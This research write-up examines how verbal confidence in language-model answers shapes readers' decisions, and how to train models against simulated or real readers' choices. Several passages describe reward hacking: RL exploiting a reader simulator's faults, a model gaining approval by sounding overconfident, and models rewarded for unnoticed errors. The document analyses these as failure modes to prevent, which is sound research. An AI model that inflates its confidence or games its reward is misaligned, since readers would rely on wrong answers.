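Suppose a model says "likely" about answers that are right 75% of the time, and half its readers take the word to mean 60% and the other half 90%. The average reading is correct, but the first group ignores some answers it should use, and the second uses some it should ignore. With evenly spread thresholds, the average payoff falls from 0.281 to 0.270. Training on readers' decisions can teach the model a word whose average reading is right, but only wording that people read alike, perhaps a number, removes the rest of the loss.

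Readers differ in how they respond to the same text. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used about 21,000 decisions that people made after reading an explanation. Predicting the majority's choice for every case would match only 72.9% of individual decisions.

Steyvers and colleagues tested how wording affects people's trust in a model. Across their two main experiments, 301 people estimated how likely answers were to be right. In one experiment, the responses began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. People were more confident in an answer when its wording was more certain. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57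 with none.

The researchers then kept only the estimates where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" for a low one. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated than with the models' ordinary explanations, and it better separated right answers from wrong ones. So even three fixed phrases can convey some of the information in a model's internal probability about whether its answer is right.

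However, people's own final answers were no more accurate. They were answering hard multiple-choice questions and had nothing to consult except the model. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only a reader who has a better option than relying on it, such as looking it up or asking an expert. The derivation assumes that readers have such an option, since it gives a reader who doesn't rely on the answer a payoff of zero rather than a loss.

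### Can simulated readers stand in for people?

LACIE and the forecast method both trained on simulated readers, and both did well when people replaced them. But the simulated readers didn't behave quite like people. After LACIE training, the simulated listener accepted 55% of Mistral-7B's right answers, down from 76%, while people accepted 81%, down from 84%. This mismatch did no harm, but it would have if people had been easier to convince of wrong answers than the simulated listener was.

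Band and colleagues compared people's readings with Claude 2's. For plain paragraphs without hedges, the correlation was 0.99, because both treated the text as certain. For paragraphs from the fully trained model, it was 0.63. The correlation between people on these paragraphs was 0.89, though on a small sample. Claude 2's simulation of readers is therefore least reliable on the kind of text that the training is meant to improve.

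Band and colleagues also used an unusual group of human readers. Of 117 workers who took a first test, 32 gave the expected reading, and the best 15 of those went on to the main task. Five were later removed because their agreement with Claude had dropped sharply. This was a reasonable way to exclude careless workers, but it also favoured people who read the way Claude does.

Fitting the simulator to real decisions is a more direct solution. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* does this with five small networks that take their input from a larger language model. They predict 71.0% of individual decisions, close to the 72.9% ceiling, and their predicted probabilities have an ECE of 0.04. But that accuracy applies to the kinds of explanation people had already seen, whereas reinforcement learning produces new ones. It favours those that the simulator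 overrates, just as RLHF exploits the faults of a reward model. For this reason, Band and colleagues penalised their model for drifting from its starting point. A developer could also periodically collect human decisions on the new explanations.

### Persuasion and the need for the truth

A persuasive answer can change a reader's decision without being any more likely to be right. A model rewarded for approval would gain from sounding more confident. Scoring readers' decisions discourages this, as long as someone other than the reader establishes the truth. If a confident tone raises readers' belief from 70% to 90% about answers that are right 70% of the time, the average payoff falls from 0.245 to 0.225, the same loss as if the model had stated 90% instead of 70%.

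The protection depends on varied thresholds. If every reader relies on any answer they think is more than 60% likely to be right, the model's score doesn't drop when it sounds certain about an answer that is 70% likely to be right. Many chatbot users may behave this way, since people in Zhou and colleagues' study relied on most plain answers and few hedged ones. Decisions collected from ordinary use, with no control over the stakes, might therefore teach a model when to hedge but not how strongly.

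The protection disappears if the reader who relied on the answer also decides whether it was right. If readers count every answer they relied on as right, the average payoff is c − c²/2 whether or not the answer is right, and this is highest at 100% confidence. Real readers catch some errors, which would weaken the effect, but the problem is the same as with a rater whose verdict depends on the model's tone.

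Sometimes events show whether an answer was correct, without a rater. A program that a user copied crashes, or a train turns out not to run on Sundays. But many mistakes go unnoticed, such as a wrong date in an essay that nobody checks. A developer who counted every answer without a reported problem as correct would reward the model for these mistakes.
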